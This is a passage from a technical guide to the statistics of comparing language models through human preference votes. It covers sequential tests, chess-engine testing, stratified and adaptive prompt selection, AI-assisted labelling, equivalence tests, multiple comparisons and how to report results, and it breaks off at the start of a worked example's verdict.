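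Gao and colleagues also adapted SERPANT to this setting and found that it could produce too many false alarms. SERPANT assumes that each item is an independent draw from the same source, but on a fixed benchmark, one model may be better on some items and worse on others, and answers within one conversation may depend on each other. For example, if the items that suit B come first, a gambler betting on B can reach a wealth of 20 even though the models are equal overall. BB-EDGE avoids this by giving each group of items a stake proportional to its share of the benchmark. The finding doesn't apply to live votes on fresh, randomly drawn prompts, but a team that uses an e-process with a fixed list of prompts should at least put them in random order, as Khosravi and Huo require.

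### Testing chess engines

Developers of the open-source chess program Stockfish have used Wald's test on a large scale since 2013. When someone proposes a change to the program, a system called Fishtest has volunteers' computers play the new version against the old one until the score reaches a threshold. The usual error rates are 5% in each direction, so the thresholds are ±ln 19, or ±2.94.

A typical first test compares a gain of 0 Elo points with a gain of 2. Fishtest adjusts the Elo scale for draws, so that a point provides as much evidence per game as an ordinary Elo point would without draws. Two points on this scale correspond to a margin of 0.0029, and each game provides about 0.000017 nats of evidence.

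| True effect of the change | Average number of games |
|---|---|
| Loses 10 points | 16,000 |
| Loses 2 points | 59,000 |
| No effect | 160,000 |
| Gains 1 point | 260,000 |
| Gains 2 points | 160,000 |

A fixed test with the same error rates would take about 327,000 games every time. The sequential test saves the most games on harmful changes, which it rejects quickly. This helps when developers try many ideas and most don't work.

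A change that passes the first test usually has to pass a second with more time per move. A useless change has a 5% chance of passing each test, so it passes both less than once in 400 attempts. Fishtest also plays each opening twice, with the two versions swapping colours. This cancels the advantage of playing White, much as showing each pair of answers in both orders cancels a judge's position bias. Fishtest treats the two games as a single observation to allow for the correlation between games that share an opening.

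## Choosing which prompts to judge

So far, the team has drawn its prompts at random from those it cares about. It could instead choose prompts that separate the two models better, but this usually reduces the number of judgments needed only slightly. The reduction depends on how much the win rate varies from prompt to prompt and how well the team can predict that variation before anyone votes.

### Fixing the mix of prompts

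Suppose again that half of all prompts ask for code, where B wins 70% of judgments, and half ask for letters, where B wins 40%. In a random sample of 1,000 prompts, the number of coding prompts has a standard deviation of about 16. Each coding prompt that replaces a letter prompt adds 0.3 to B's expected wins, so chance variation in the mix typically moves the total by about 5 wins. Stratified sampling removes this variation by fixing the mix in advance, here at 500 prompts of each type.

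Stratifying removes only the variance between types, which in this example is 9% of the total, so the team needs about 955 judgments instead of 1,051. To get the full saving, the team has to calculate the standard error within each type. If it runs an ordinary sign test on the stratified sample, it gets less than half of the saving.

A team that has already collected a random sample can get almost the same benefit by calculating B's win rate separately for code and for letters, then averaging the two with equal weights. Either method helps only if the team knows what share of its users' prompts each type makes up and B's win rate differs between types, so sorting prompts by length saves no judgments if B does equally well on short and long ones.

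Much larger savings are possible when outcomes are easy to predict. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) measured the accuracy of image classifiers and grouped the test images by how likely the classifier was to be right. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, this matched the precision of about ten times as many randomly chosen labels. The gain was about fivefold on a set of car pictures and zero on a third set, Dmlab Frames.

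To cut the number of votes tenfold, the groups have to account for 90% of the variance. A good classifier's confidence can come close to that, but people's preferences are harder to predict because tastes differ. Stratifying is therefore unlikely to reduce the number of votes by much more than a factor of two in close comparisons. Correcting human votes with an AI judge has the same practical limit, and the two methods overlap. Fogliato and colleagues found that after stratifying by a model's predictions, also using predictions to correct the estimate made little difference.

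### Judging more where outcomes vary more

With proportional allocation, a type that makes up half of all prompts gets half of the judgments. Neyman allocation instead gives each type judgments in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its outcomes. This minimises the variance of the estimated average for a fixed total number of judgments. *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces the method to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman.

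The method is useful when some groups vary much more than others. In a survey of company profits, for example, it makes sense to sample a larger share of the big firms, whose profits vary more. It helps little with votes, because the standard deviation of a vote, √(p(1 − p)), changes little when p is near one half.

| Win rate | Standard deviation of a vote |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.490 |
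| 0.7 | 0.458 |
| 0.8 | 0.400 |
| 0.9 | 0.300 |

In the example, Neyman allocation gives 48.3% of the judgments to code and 51.7% to letters. This lowers the number needed from 955 to 954.

A bad guess about the standard deviations can add far more judgments than a good one saves. If the team gave 80% of its judgments to letters, it would need about 1,430. *TS-Neyman* proposes an algorithm that estimates the standard deviations during the study, but in a close preference comparison there is almost nothing to learn. Even for image classifiers, where outcomes vary more between groups, Fogliato and colleagues found that Neyman allocation only sometimes improved on proportional allocation, which they considered consistently reliable.

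### The worst case for any allocation

Lee gives a different argument for the same advice, based on a worst-case theorem (Theorem 3.5). Let w_i be the share of prompts of type i, and N_i the number of judgments the team collects on that type, out of n in total. The theorem covers every pattern of margins whose average squared margin, weighted by w_i, is at least some fixed value.

An opponent who knows the team's plan and wants to hide a difference of that size would put all of it into the type with the smallest ratio N_i/w_i, which has the fewest judgments relative to its share. The smallest ratio can never exceed n, and it equals n only if every type gets exactly its share of the judgments. Proportional allocation therefore leaves no type where the difference would be easier to hide than in the others.

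Lee concludes that no allocation can give an underpowered study enough power when the difference is "diffuse", meaning spread evenly over many types. The proof doesn't show this, because its worst case is a difference concentrated in a single type. In the proof, the opponent also chooses the margins after seeing how many judgments each type received. In a real study the margins are fixed before the first judgment, so a team that adapts to early results doesn't face such an opponent.

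The conclusion about diffuse differences is still correct, but for a simpler reason. If the margin has the same size d on every type of prompt, each judgment provides about 2d² nats whichever type it comes from, so the total depends only on the number of judgments, even in an adaptive study. In a close comparison, proportional allocation is also nearly optimal for estimating the average margin, because votes vary about equally on every type and Neyman's rule then reduces to proportional allocation.

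### Screening for the prompts that differ

If the difference is concentrated in a few types, the team could look for them first. Lee proposes a two-stage procedure:

1. Collect b judgments on each of m prompt types and calculate the observed margin on each.
2. Keep the 10–30% of types with the largest squared margins.
3. Spend the remaining judgments on those types, in proportion to their shares.
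4. Run a two-sided test on the judgments from the second stage.

According to Lee's Theorem 3.6, the probability of error then falls exponentially at a rate set by the average squared margin of the types with the largest margins, instead of the average over all types. Lee recommends the procedure if the selected types account for at least 1.5 times their proportional share of the sum of squared margins. For example, if the team keeps 20% of the types, those types should account for at least 30% of the sum.

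In Lee's simulation, two-stage allocation had more power than proportional allocation when a few prompt types accounted for most of the difference between the models. It had less power when all types were similar, because the screening judgments were wasted. Even in the favourable case, screening often picked the wrong types. It still helped, because the types it kept accounted for more of the difference than a random selection would have.

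Real votes gave much weaker results. Lee tested both methods on existing collections by drawing from their recorded judgments. On Arena, where almost every prompt has only one vote for a given pair of models, Lee had to group prompts into broad types, such as languages. Screening didn't raise power on average, and it lowered power for some pairs. On MT-Bench, where each question could serve as its own type, mean power over 15 pairs of models rose from 0.067 to 0.081. The largest gain for any pair was 0.175, and most pairs didn't gain.

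A power of 0.067 or 0.081 is barely above the test's 5% false-alarm rate. Yet half of these MT-Bench pairs have margins wide enough that about 30 judgments should give 90% power, so the tests in the replay must have used very few judgments. The gain is therefore weak evidence about studies of a realistic size.

The procedure also has problems that no replay would fix, starting with the number of judgments it requires. Lee recommends screening each type with at least 10 ln m judgments, where m is the number of types. With 20 types, that is 30 each and 600 in total, more than half of the 1,051 that a simple test needs to detect a margin of 0.05. The remaining 451 could detect a margin of about 0.076, so the selected types would need a margin at least that large for the procedure to do as well as the simple test. With 100 types, screening would take 4,700 judgments. Treating each of MT-Bench's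 80 questions as a type would require 3,520 judgments for each pair of models, but MT-Bench has only about 3,300 human votes across all 15 pairs.

Thirty judgments are also too few to identify any but the largest margins, because the standard error of each margin is then 0.09. Even if the two models were identical, the largest of 20 observed margins would typically be about 0.2.

Opposite margins also cancel in the final test. Suppose the screening works perfectly and keeps four equally common types. B's margin is +0.20 on two of them and −0.20 on the other two. The second-stage votes then split evenly, and a test of the pooled win rate finds no difference. Theorem 3.6 doesn't account for this because its proof again uses a likelihood ratio that requires knowing the margins. A better test would count how often a second-stage vote agrees with the first-stage leader on the same type. If the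 models are equal on every type, the votes agree half the time. In this example they would agree 70% of the time, and a one-sided test would need only 54 second-stage votes.

Even with that repair, the test can favor the model that people like less overall. Suppose 20% of prompts ask for code, where B wins 70%, and 80% ask for letters, where B wins 40%. B's average win rate is 46%, so people prefer A overall. But the margin is larger on code, so the screening tends to keep code prompts, and the second stage then shows a clear win for B. That result is useful to a team that wants to know where the models differ, but it would lead a team choosing one model for all its users to pick the wrong one.

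### Choosing prompts without changing the question

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this error by weighting each judgment according to how the team chose its prompt. Their test is an e-process, the gambler's wealth from the section on stopping. A win for B multiplies the wealth by 2ν, and a loss multiplies it by 2(1 − ν). Each judgment on prompt i also multiplies the wealth by w_i/s_i, where w_i is now the share of prompt i among the prompts the team cares about, and s_i is the probability that the team draws it.

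The team draws prompt i with probability s_i and multiplies the result by w_i/s_i, so the prompt's contribution to the average is proportional to w_i regardless of s_i. If judges have no overall preference, the average factor is 1 however the team chooses prompts, as long as every prompt has some chance of being chosen. The team can change the probabilities after each judgment, and poor choices slow the test down but don't make it invalid.

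To find the best probabilities, let p_i be B's win rate on prompt i, and suppose B is the better model. The logarithm of the wealth grows fastest when

s_i is proportional to w_i (ν/(1 − ν))^(p_i),

so the team should draw more of the prompts that B is likely to win. With ν set to B's overall win rate p, the growth rate is

G* = ln Σ w_i (2p)^(p_i) (2(1 − p))^(1−p_i).

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues consider two equally common prompts with win rates of 0.9 and 0.6, so p is 0.75. With random sampling, the average growth is KL(0.75‖½) = 0.131 nats per judgment. All of this growth comes from the first prompt, because B wins the second too rarely for a bet of this size to produce growth on average. The best rule draws the first prompt 58% of the time and gives its judgments less weight, which makes the average growth the same on both prompts.

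| | Growth on the 0.9 prompt | Growth on the 0.6 prompt | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each prompt 50% of the time | 0.296 | −0.034 | 0.131 |
| First prompt 58%, second 42% | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.144 |

The higher rate reduces the number of judgments by about 9%, even though the team in this example knows both win rates exactly.

The gain is similar for code and letters. With win rates of 0.7 and 0.4, G* is 0.0055 nats and the ordinary rate is 0.0050, so the team saves about 8%. Stratifying would save slightly more, and the team would need to know only the types, not the win rates. Near an even split, the best rule multiplies the growth rate by about 1 + 4Var(δ_i), where δ_i is the margin on prompt i. The two savings are close because stratified sampling removes this same variance between prompts.

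In a simulation by Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, active sampling saved about 27% of judgments. According to the formula, a saving that large requires the margin to vary between prompts with a standard deviation of about 0.3, twice that in the example with code and letters.

In practice, the team knows neither the win rates nor which model is better. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues therefore mix two rules, one for choosing prompts likely to give evidence for B and one for A, and shift towards the rule for whichever model is ahead. They use a language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, to predict the win rates. They give it ten earlier prompts with their winners, along with the remaining prompts, and it selects the ten that it predicts will give the clearest results.

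The table shows how often each method needed fewer judgments than random sampling on three existing collections of preferences. The "uncertainty" method favours prompts where the predicted win rate is close to one half.

| Collection | Predicted winners: fewer judgments | Standard error (points) | Predicted winners: correct result | Uncertainty: fewer judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 57.3% | 7.0 | 91.7% | 12.2% |
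| PPE | 56.8% | 2.9 | 85.7% | 38.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 59.3% | 4.3 | 97.5% | 17.4% |

A useless method would need fewer judgments about half the time by chance. The LMArena result is only one standard error above one half, and the other two are a little more than two standard errors above it. Together the three results are fairly good evidence of a gain, but they don't show how large it is.

The ranking experiments give a better idea of how much choosing prompts can reduce the number of judgments. When every comparison had the same permitted error rate, using predicted winners to choose prompts cut quicksort's judgments by 21% on UltraFeedback and 4% on LMArena, but increased them by 5% on PPE. When the method allowed more errors on nearly tied pairs, the reductions were 43% on UltraFeedback, 28% on LMArena and 20% on PPE. So choosing prompts helped most when each decision needed little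 evidence. A team that insists on a 5% error rate for a close pair shouldn't count on reductions that large.

Selecting uncertain prompts did badly for two reasons. These prompts are the best for estimating a win rate precisely, but votes vary so little from one prompt to another that there is hardly any precision to gain. Neither model has much of an advantage on them, so they also give little evidence about which is better. The quality of the predictions matters too. In the table, the uncertainty method used a simple statistical model. With the language model's predictions, it beat random sampling 35% of the time on LMArena, 41% on PPE and 68% on UltraFeedback. The UltraFeedback figure is higher than the predicted-winner method's, although the uncertainty method was right slightly less often there (95.4%). Choosing prompts on which the two answers looked most different also did worse than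 random sampling on all three collections.

The published settings don't seem to match the experiments' results. Under those settings, 99.9% of draws come from the ten prompts that the language model named. If a pair of models has 200 equally common prompts, each of the ten has a target share of 1/200 and a probability of about 1/10, so its weight is about 1/20. Before weighting, even a win multiplies the wealth by less than 2, so the wealth should fall at least tenfold after almost every judgment and the test should hardly ever stop early. Yet many tests did stop early, which suggests that the experiments used other weights. If so, the guarantee on errors wouldn't apply to them. A team that adopts the method should spread its draws over all the prompts and calculate the weights from the probabilities it actually uses.

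The method is cheap if it works. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that the language model costs 2 to 10 cents for each human judgment saved.

### Letting an AI judge choose what people label

An AI judge can also help choose prompts after both models have answered them, when it can use the answers as well as the prompt. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) presents a method called SOLD for testing whether an update made a model more accurate. Each prompt scores +1 if only the new version answers it correctly, −1 if only the old version does and 0 otherwise. The average score is the change in accuracy. The developer sets a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points, and the result is "improved" if accuracy rises by more than the tolerance, "worsened" if it falls by more than that and "negligible" otherwise.

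SOLD runs four one-sided betting tests on the same labels. One tests whether the change is above the tolerance, another tests whether it is below minus the tolerance, and the other two test the opposite claims. To call an update negligible, the developer has to rule out both an improvement and a decline larger than the tolerance. Each test has to reach a wealth of 40, which keeps the chance of a wrong verdict to 5% no matter when labelling stops.

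Before anyone labels a prompt, the AI judge estimates the probability of each score on every prompt in the pool. Write m for its expected score on one prompt, M for the average of m over the pool, and r for how often the method labels this prompt compared with uniform sampling. After a person gives the prompt a score of Y, the estimated change in accuracy is

Z = M + (Y − m)/r.

This applies prediction-powered inference to one label at a time. The test for an improvement then multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(Z − tolerance), where λ is the size of the bet.

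Zhou and colleagues show that choosing r by Neyman allocation, which minimises the variance of Z, can make a betting test very slow. Suppose that on one prompt the judge gives a 99% chance that only the new version is right, and a 0.5% chance to each of the other two outcomes. On a second prompt, it gives each version a 40% chance of being the only one that is right. The standard deviation of the score is 0.157 on the first prompt and 0.894 on the second, so Neyman allocation labels the first prompt about a sixth as often as the second.

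The judge predicts a score of 0.985 on the first prompt, but the actual score could be −1. That is 1.985 lower, and dividing by a small r magnifies the gap. The bet therefore has to be small enough that the gambler would have some wealth left after this outcome, even if it never happens.

The table shows the results for a large pool with equal numbers of the two kinds of prompt, a tolerance of 0.05, and a judge whose probabilities are correct.

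| | Neyman allocation | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of Z | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Lowest possible Z | −6.1 | −1.5 |
| Largest safe bet λ | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| Growth per label (nats) | 0.063 | 0.18 |
| Labels to reach a wealth of 40 | about 60 | about 20 |

Neyman allocation lowers the variance by a third but needs about three times as many labels. The problem gets worse as the judge becomes more confident, because the method then labels the judge's confident predictions even less often.

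SOLD instead chooses the labelling rates that maximise the wealth's growth. It labels every prompt at a rate at least proportional to how far the score could fall below the judge's prediction, and uses its remaining labels where they increase growth the most. Zhou and colleagues prove that no other test that bets on Z needs fewer draws on average as the permitted error rate approaches zero.

They compared SOLD with other methods in simulations with 3,000 prompts and on real updates. They replayed four updates on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. The table gives the average number of labels each method needed, divided by SOLD's average.

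| Method | Simulations | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SOLD | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform sampling, corrected by the judge | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Half Neyman, half uniform, corrected by the judge | 1.64 | 1.82 |
| Uniform sampling without the judge | 2.45 | 5.41 |
| Neyman allocation, corrected by the judge | 6.49 | 9.47 |

In the simulations, SOLD needed between 23 and 159 labels when the two versions agreed on 85% of prompts, because those prompts needed no label. When every prompt might need one, it took between 128 and 1,535. The highest count was for a change of 7 points, just above the tolerance of 5, with a judge that was 84.1% accurate. With a 99.9% accurate judge, the same decision took 518 labels. Neyman allocation instead needed more labels with the more accurate judge, 2,743 at 99.9% accuracy compared with 1,426 at 93.3%.

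On EVOUNA, a set of answers that people had marked correct or incorrect, SOLD needed the fewest labels in 12 of 16 cases. No method gave a wrong verdict in any replay on real data.

Most of the reduction in labels comes from using the judge to correct the estimate rather than from choosing prompts. On MMLU-Pro, the correction alone cut the number of labels by about 75% compared with uniform sampling without the judge. Choosing the prompts then cut the remaining number by about 26%.

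### What carries over to preferences

These results are about accuracy, but a team could apply the same approach to preferences by scoring a vote for B as +1, a vote for A as −1 and a tie as 0. Without ties, the average score is 2δ, so a tolerance of 0.05 on this scale is a margin of 0.025. The three possible verdicts are useful here too, because a team can stop once it has shown that any difference is too small to matter. The warning about using Neyman allocation with an overconfident AI judge also applies. When Zhou and colleagues made the judge's probabilities far too extreme, SOLD needed nearly twice as many labels if it didn't recalibrate those probabilities during the study.

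The savings from choosing prompts probably won't carry over in full to preference judgments. In the simulations, uniform sampling with the same correction needed 29% more labels than SOLD when the judge was 99.9% accurate, but only 4% more when it was 84.1% accurate. GPT-5.2 matched only 68% of individual Arena votes. People disagree with one another, so a well-calibrated judge can rarely be 99% sure how the next person will vote. If its predictions all lie between 20% and 80%, the standard deviation of the score lies between 0.8 and 1, so there is little reason to label some prompts much more often than others.

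Preference evaluations also have fewer prompts that can be scored without a judge. If two versions choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, the difference between their scores is 0, and nobody has to check the answer. Two models rarely write identical replies to an open-ended prompt, so almost every prompt may need a vote.

Finally, SOLD reuses the label when it draws the same prompt again. This is reasonable if a fixed answer key determines whether an answer is correct, but one person's vote doesn't determine what other people would prefer. A team that reused votes would learn how one set of voters judged its pool of prompts. To learn what people in general prefer, the team should ask a new person each time it draws a prompt and count every vote towards its budget.

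## Reading and reporting the result

Suppose a team collects the 1,051 judgments it planned, and B wins 556 of them. A two-sided 5% test requires 558 wins, so the result isn't significant. The 95% confidence interval for the margin runs from −0.001 to 0.059, which includes 0.05. The team therefore can't conclude that the true margin is smaller than 0.05, even though the study had a 90% chance of detecting a margin of that size.

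### What a non-significant result leaves open

A 95% confidence interval contains the margins that a two-sided 5% test wouldn't reject. If B's observed share of wins is p̂, the usual approximation is

p̂ − 1/2 ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The normal-approximation interval works badly when there are few judgments and one model wins nearly all of them. If B wins 19 of 20, the 95% interval for its win rate is 0.85 to 1.05, but a win rate can't exceed 1. The Wilson interval, which the *evalci* library (2026) uses for accuracy scores, gives 0.76 to 0.99.

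The minimum detectable margin is the smallest true margin the study was likely to detect, as judged before anyone voted. It isn't an upper limit on the true margin once the votes are in. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, show that a confidence interval can include effects that the study would almost certainly have detected. In the example, the study had a 97% chance of detecting a true margin of 0.059, yet the interval includes 0.059.

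They also show why "not significant, despite high power" is a poor rule for declaring two treatments equal. With 1,051 judgments, two models count as equal under this rule if the observed margin is below 0.030. With 10,000 judgments, the margin must be below 0.010. A team that observed a margin of 0.015 in 10,000 judgments could not call the models equal, although its interval of 0.005 to 0.025 rules out a margin of 0.05. The larger study is better evidence that the models are close, but the rule makes that harder to conclude.

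Lee makes the related point that an inconclusive preference test isn't evidence of equivalence, and sensibly recommends reporting the detectable margin beside the win rate. Lee also suggests putting the observed margin into the planning formula and calling the comparison underpowered if the result exceeds the budget. That label is less informative than the interval, because it applies to every non-significant result, even if the models are identical. A non-significant observed margin is below 0.98/√n, so the formula always gives at least 2.7 times as many judgments as the team collected.

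### Showing that two models are about equal

To show that two models are close, the team first has to say how close. Call the largest margin it would regard as negligible the tolerance. An equivalence test then starts from the assumption that the true margin is at least as large as the tolerance, and the votes have to disprove it. The standard method, which *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* credits to Schuirmann and Westlake, works as follows for a tolerance of 0.05:

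1. Test whether the margin is below 0.05, with a one-sided 5% test.
2. Test whether the margin is above −0.05, with another one-sided 5% test.
3. Declare the models equivalent within 0.05 only if both tests succeed.

This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5% error rate.

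If the true margin is zero, the observed margin can stray too far in either direction, so half of the permitted miss probability β goes to each side. The number of judgments is

n = (z_(1−α) + z_(1−β/2))²/(4 × tolerance²).

For α = 0.05 and 90% power, both constants are 1.645 and the study needs about 1,080 judgments, slightly more than the 1,051 needed to detect a margin of 0.05. With 1,082 judgments, the observed margin must be below 0.025 to show equivalence, so B must win between 514 and 568 of them. If the true margin is 0.02, the same study has a 63% chance of showing equivalence. Raising that chance to 90% takes about 2,380 judgments.

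The table shows four possible results for a tolerance of 0.05.

| Judgments | Wins for B | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56 | −0.04 to 0.16 | −0.02 to 0.14 | Inconclusive |
| 1,082 | 552 | −0.020 to 0.040 | −0.015 to 0.035 | Equivalent within 0.05 |
| 1,082 | 600 | 0.025 to 0.084 | 0.030 to 0.080 | B preferred, perhaps by less than 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 5,150 | 0.005 to 0.025 | 0.007 to 0.023 | B preferred, but by less than 0.05 |

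In the last row, the models are both significantly different and equivalent within the tolerance, because a large enough study can detect a difference too small to matter. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, had more than 11,000 paired trials and used equivalence tests for this reason. It reported the smallest tolerance that its data would support, rather than fixing one. For preferences, the smallest tolerance is the observed margin, ignoring its sign, plus 1.645 standard errors. For the 56–44 result, it is 0.14, which would be too wide for most decisions.

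A team that sets a tolerance should choose it before seeing the results and explain the choice. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested all 28 pairs among the eight models in its "ceiling" group, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points on a measure called fidelity deviation. It argued that 5 points was negligible because the gap between this group and the "high-fidelity" models was 30 to 48 points, and it repeated the tests at 3 and 7 points.

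Published claims of equivalence often lack a tolerance. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 claims that a model compressed to save memory performs about as well as the original. None had a tolerance stated in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six included the measured score.

Singh also calculated how many test items such claims need, but the formula uses z_(1−β) where it should use z_(1−β/2). The resulting counts give 60% power instead of the stated 80%. In one example, two compressed versions of a model differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 maths problems. Singh says that showing they are within 2 points of each other takes 2,730 problems, but the correct constant gives about 3,780. Correcting the error strengthens Singh's case that the evaluations are too small.

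A study that finds no difference may not rule out a sizable one. If 100 judgments split 50–50, the true margin could still be almost 0.10 in either direction. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, found that a method for rechecking a model's answers changed no outcome in any of 26 distinct test settings, but the 95% upper limit on the share of settings where it would change one was 10.9%.

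Two models that are equivalent on average can still differ on individual prompts. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 145 of them, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those 145, they got different questions right.

### Significant results from small studies

A significant result from a small study tends to overstate the true margin, because only an unusually large observed margin can reach significance. Suppose the true margin is 0.05 and the team collects 200 judgments. The study has about 29% power, and the observed margin must be about 0.07 or more to be significant. Every significant result in B's favour therefore overstates B's lead, by a factor of 1.8 on average.

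| Judgments | Power at a true margin of 0.05 | Smallest significant margin | Average significant margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17% | 0.098 | 0.125 |
| 200 | 29% | 0.069 | 0.092 |
| 500 | 61% | 0.044 | 0.064 |
| 1,051 | 90% | 0.030 | 0.053 |

Gelman and Carlin (2014) call this factor the exaggeration ratio in *Beyond Power Calculations*. It is only 1.12 at 80% power, but they find that it becomes a problem when power is below about 50%. At very low power, a significant result may even favour the worse model. If the true margin is 0.01, a significant result from 200 judgments exaggerates it about eightfold and favours the worse model about 21% of the time.

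Their main example is a study of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had 56% girls and the others 48%. The difference was significant (p = 0.015), but earlier research suggested the real difference was at most about 1 percentage point. If the real difference were 1 point, a significant result from a study of this size would exaggerate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

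The calculation depends on a realistic guess at the true effect, which has to come from outside the study. A team comparing two leading models could use the leaderboard, where the median gap among the top 20 corresponds to a margin of about 0.018. Lakens (2025) criticises the method in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool* and quotes Gelman as saying that its value is rhetorical and that he wouldn't use it in practice. A team can act on the warning without knowing the exact ratio. If the study was too small to detect plausible margins, the team should report the interval, and should collect a fresh sample when the size of the lead matters. Stopping as soon as a result is significant also tends to exaggerate the lead.

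### The resolution ratio

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, proposes a single number to show whether a benchmark is large enough to support the gaps it displays. The resolution ratio q is the number of questions available divided by the number needed to detect a gap as large as the observed one, with 80% power at the 5% level. If q is below 1, Kotawala calls the gap unresolved. For preference judgments, the ratio would be

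q = n × (observed margin)²/1.96,

which is 0.18 for the 56–44 result.

Kotawala's own findings are about accuracy on tests where both models answer the same questions. The first set comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Comparing five models in pairs on each of four tests gave 40 comparisons, of which 11 were unresolved. All 7 gaps of 2 points or less were unresolved, as were 4 of the 10 gaps between 2 and 5 points. All the larger gaps were resolved.

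The second set is the top ten models on a later version of the leaderboard, tested on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro. Four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the ranking were unresolved, and the number rose to six when Kotawala allowed for clustering within the test's 14 subjects. The fourth and fifth models were 6.6 points apart, a gap that takes only 433 questions to detect if clustering is ignored. But the gap varied so much from subject to subject that allowing for clustering raised the requirement to 13,621. For someone interested only in those 14 subjects, in the same proportions, 433 questions are enough.

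An unresolved gap can still be statistically significant. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, Gemma-7B beat Llama-3-8B by 0.46 percentage points. Gemma alone was right on 295 questions and Llama alone on 249. McNemar's test gives p = 0.049, just under the 0.05 threshold, although the exact version gives 0.054. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power takes 20,255 questions, and HellaSwag has 10,042, so q is about one half.

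A barely significant result has a ratio of about one half, because 80% power takes about twice as many questions as 50% power.

Hoenig and Heisey object that power computed from the observed effect only restates the p-value. Kotawala agrees that q contains no information beyond the p-value for a single pair, but replies that q is meant to show how large a benchmark would have to be to detect a gap of the displayed size, not whether a ranking is true. Kotawala also finds q easier to adjust for clustering and for many comparisons.

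The reply is fair, but readers can easily mistake "unresolved" for "not significant". A ratio of 1 corresponds to p = 0.005, so a pair counts as unresolved if it fails a test at the 0.5% level. One of the four unresolved MMLU-Pro gaps had a p-value of 0.007 and a ratio of 0.92. The required number of questions is also unreliable for close pairs, because a small error in the observed gap changes it a lot.

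Sethi uses the ratio better by choosing the effect size first. Detecting a 5-point improvement would have taken 157 tasks and the study had 60, so q was 0.38. That ratio describes the study's size regardless of its results. *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) likewise argues that a power analysis isn't invalid just because someone does it after the study.

Kotawala also warns of an error that gives about half the number of questions needed. Suppose two models have accuracies of 65% and 60%, and their results on the same question have a correlation of 0.30. Comparing them takes 1,028 questions. A user might instead take a calculator's figure of 736 and multiply it by 1 − 0.30 to allow for the correlation, which gives 515. This is too low because 736 allows for the variance of only one model's score, and the difference between two independent scores has about twice that variance.

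Kotawala attributes the figure of 736 to three tools, including the R package pwr. But the formula behind pwr's test for two proportions gives 1,471 per group, and multiplying that by 0.70 gives the correct figure, about 1,030. The same method gives 736 for comparing one proportion with a fixed value.

### Comparing many models

Ten models make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about two false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5% by dividing that rate by the number of tests, so each pair has to pass a test at the 0.11% level. At a margin of 0.05 and 90% power, this raises the count per pair from 1,051 to about 2,060, and all 45 pairs together need about 93,000 judgments. Comparing one new model with nine others involves only nine pairs and takes about 1,640 judgments per pair.

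Holm's method gives the same protection and finds at least as many differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the team made, including those it doesn't report. *evalci* compared nine older models on MMLU and applied Holm's method to all 36 pairs, although it highlighted only the eight pairs of neighbours in the ranking. Three of those eight gaps weren't significant. The calculation used only each model's overall accuracy, so a test that compared the models question by question might have found more of the gaps significant.

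The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences declared significant, rather than the chance of any false alarm. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks, applied it to 36 pairs of recent models, and 34 gaps remained significant. The two exceptions were pairs of neighbours in the ranking, 1.2 and 1.9 points apart. The method suits a table of many pairs in which a few mistakes do little harm, but Holm's is better for a team about to replace a product's model based on one comparison.

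*PerfArena* (2026), which ranks models by the speed of the code they write, applied Holm's method to 78 pairs of models. It counts a model as a tied leader if no other model significantly beats it. This is better than naming a single winner on weak evidence, but "tied" means only that the test found no significant difference between the leaders. Showing that they are close would require an equivalence test.

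### A worked example

A firm uses model A and is considering B, which costs more. Before collecting any votes, it writes down that switching would be worthwhile only if B's margin is at least 0.05. It plans a two-sided 5% test with 90% power, which takes 1,051 independent judgments.

The firm draws 1,700 different prompts at random from its customers' recent requests and has 170 customers judge ten each, with the order of the answers randomised. It expects 30% ties, which leaves about seven decisive judgments per person. It assumes a correlation of 0.02 between one person's votes, based on earlier studies. The design effect is then 1 + 6 × 0.02 = 1.12, so the firm needs 1,177 decisive judgments.

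| | Result |
|---|---|
| Decisive judgments needed | 1,177 |
| Decisive judgments collected | 1,190 |
| Wins for B, wins for A, ties | 610, 580, 510 |
| B's win rate | 51.3% |
| Observed margin | 0.013 |
| 95% interval for the margin | −0.017 to 0.043 |
| Minimum detectable margin (90% power) | 0.050 |
| 90% interval, for the equivalence test | −0.013 to 0.038 |

The intervals include the design effect. The 95% interval contains zero, so the firm can't say which model customers prefer. But the 90% interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05, so the equivalence test succeeds. The firm could word its verdict like this:

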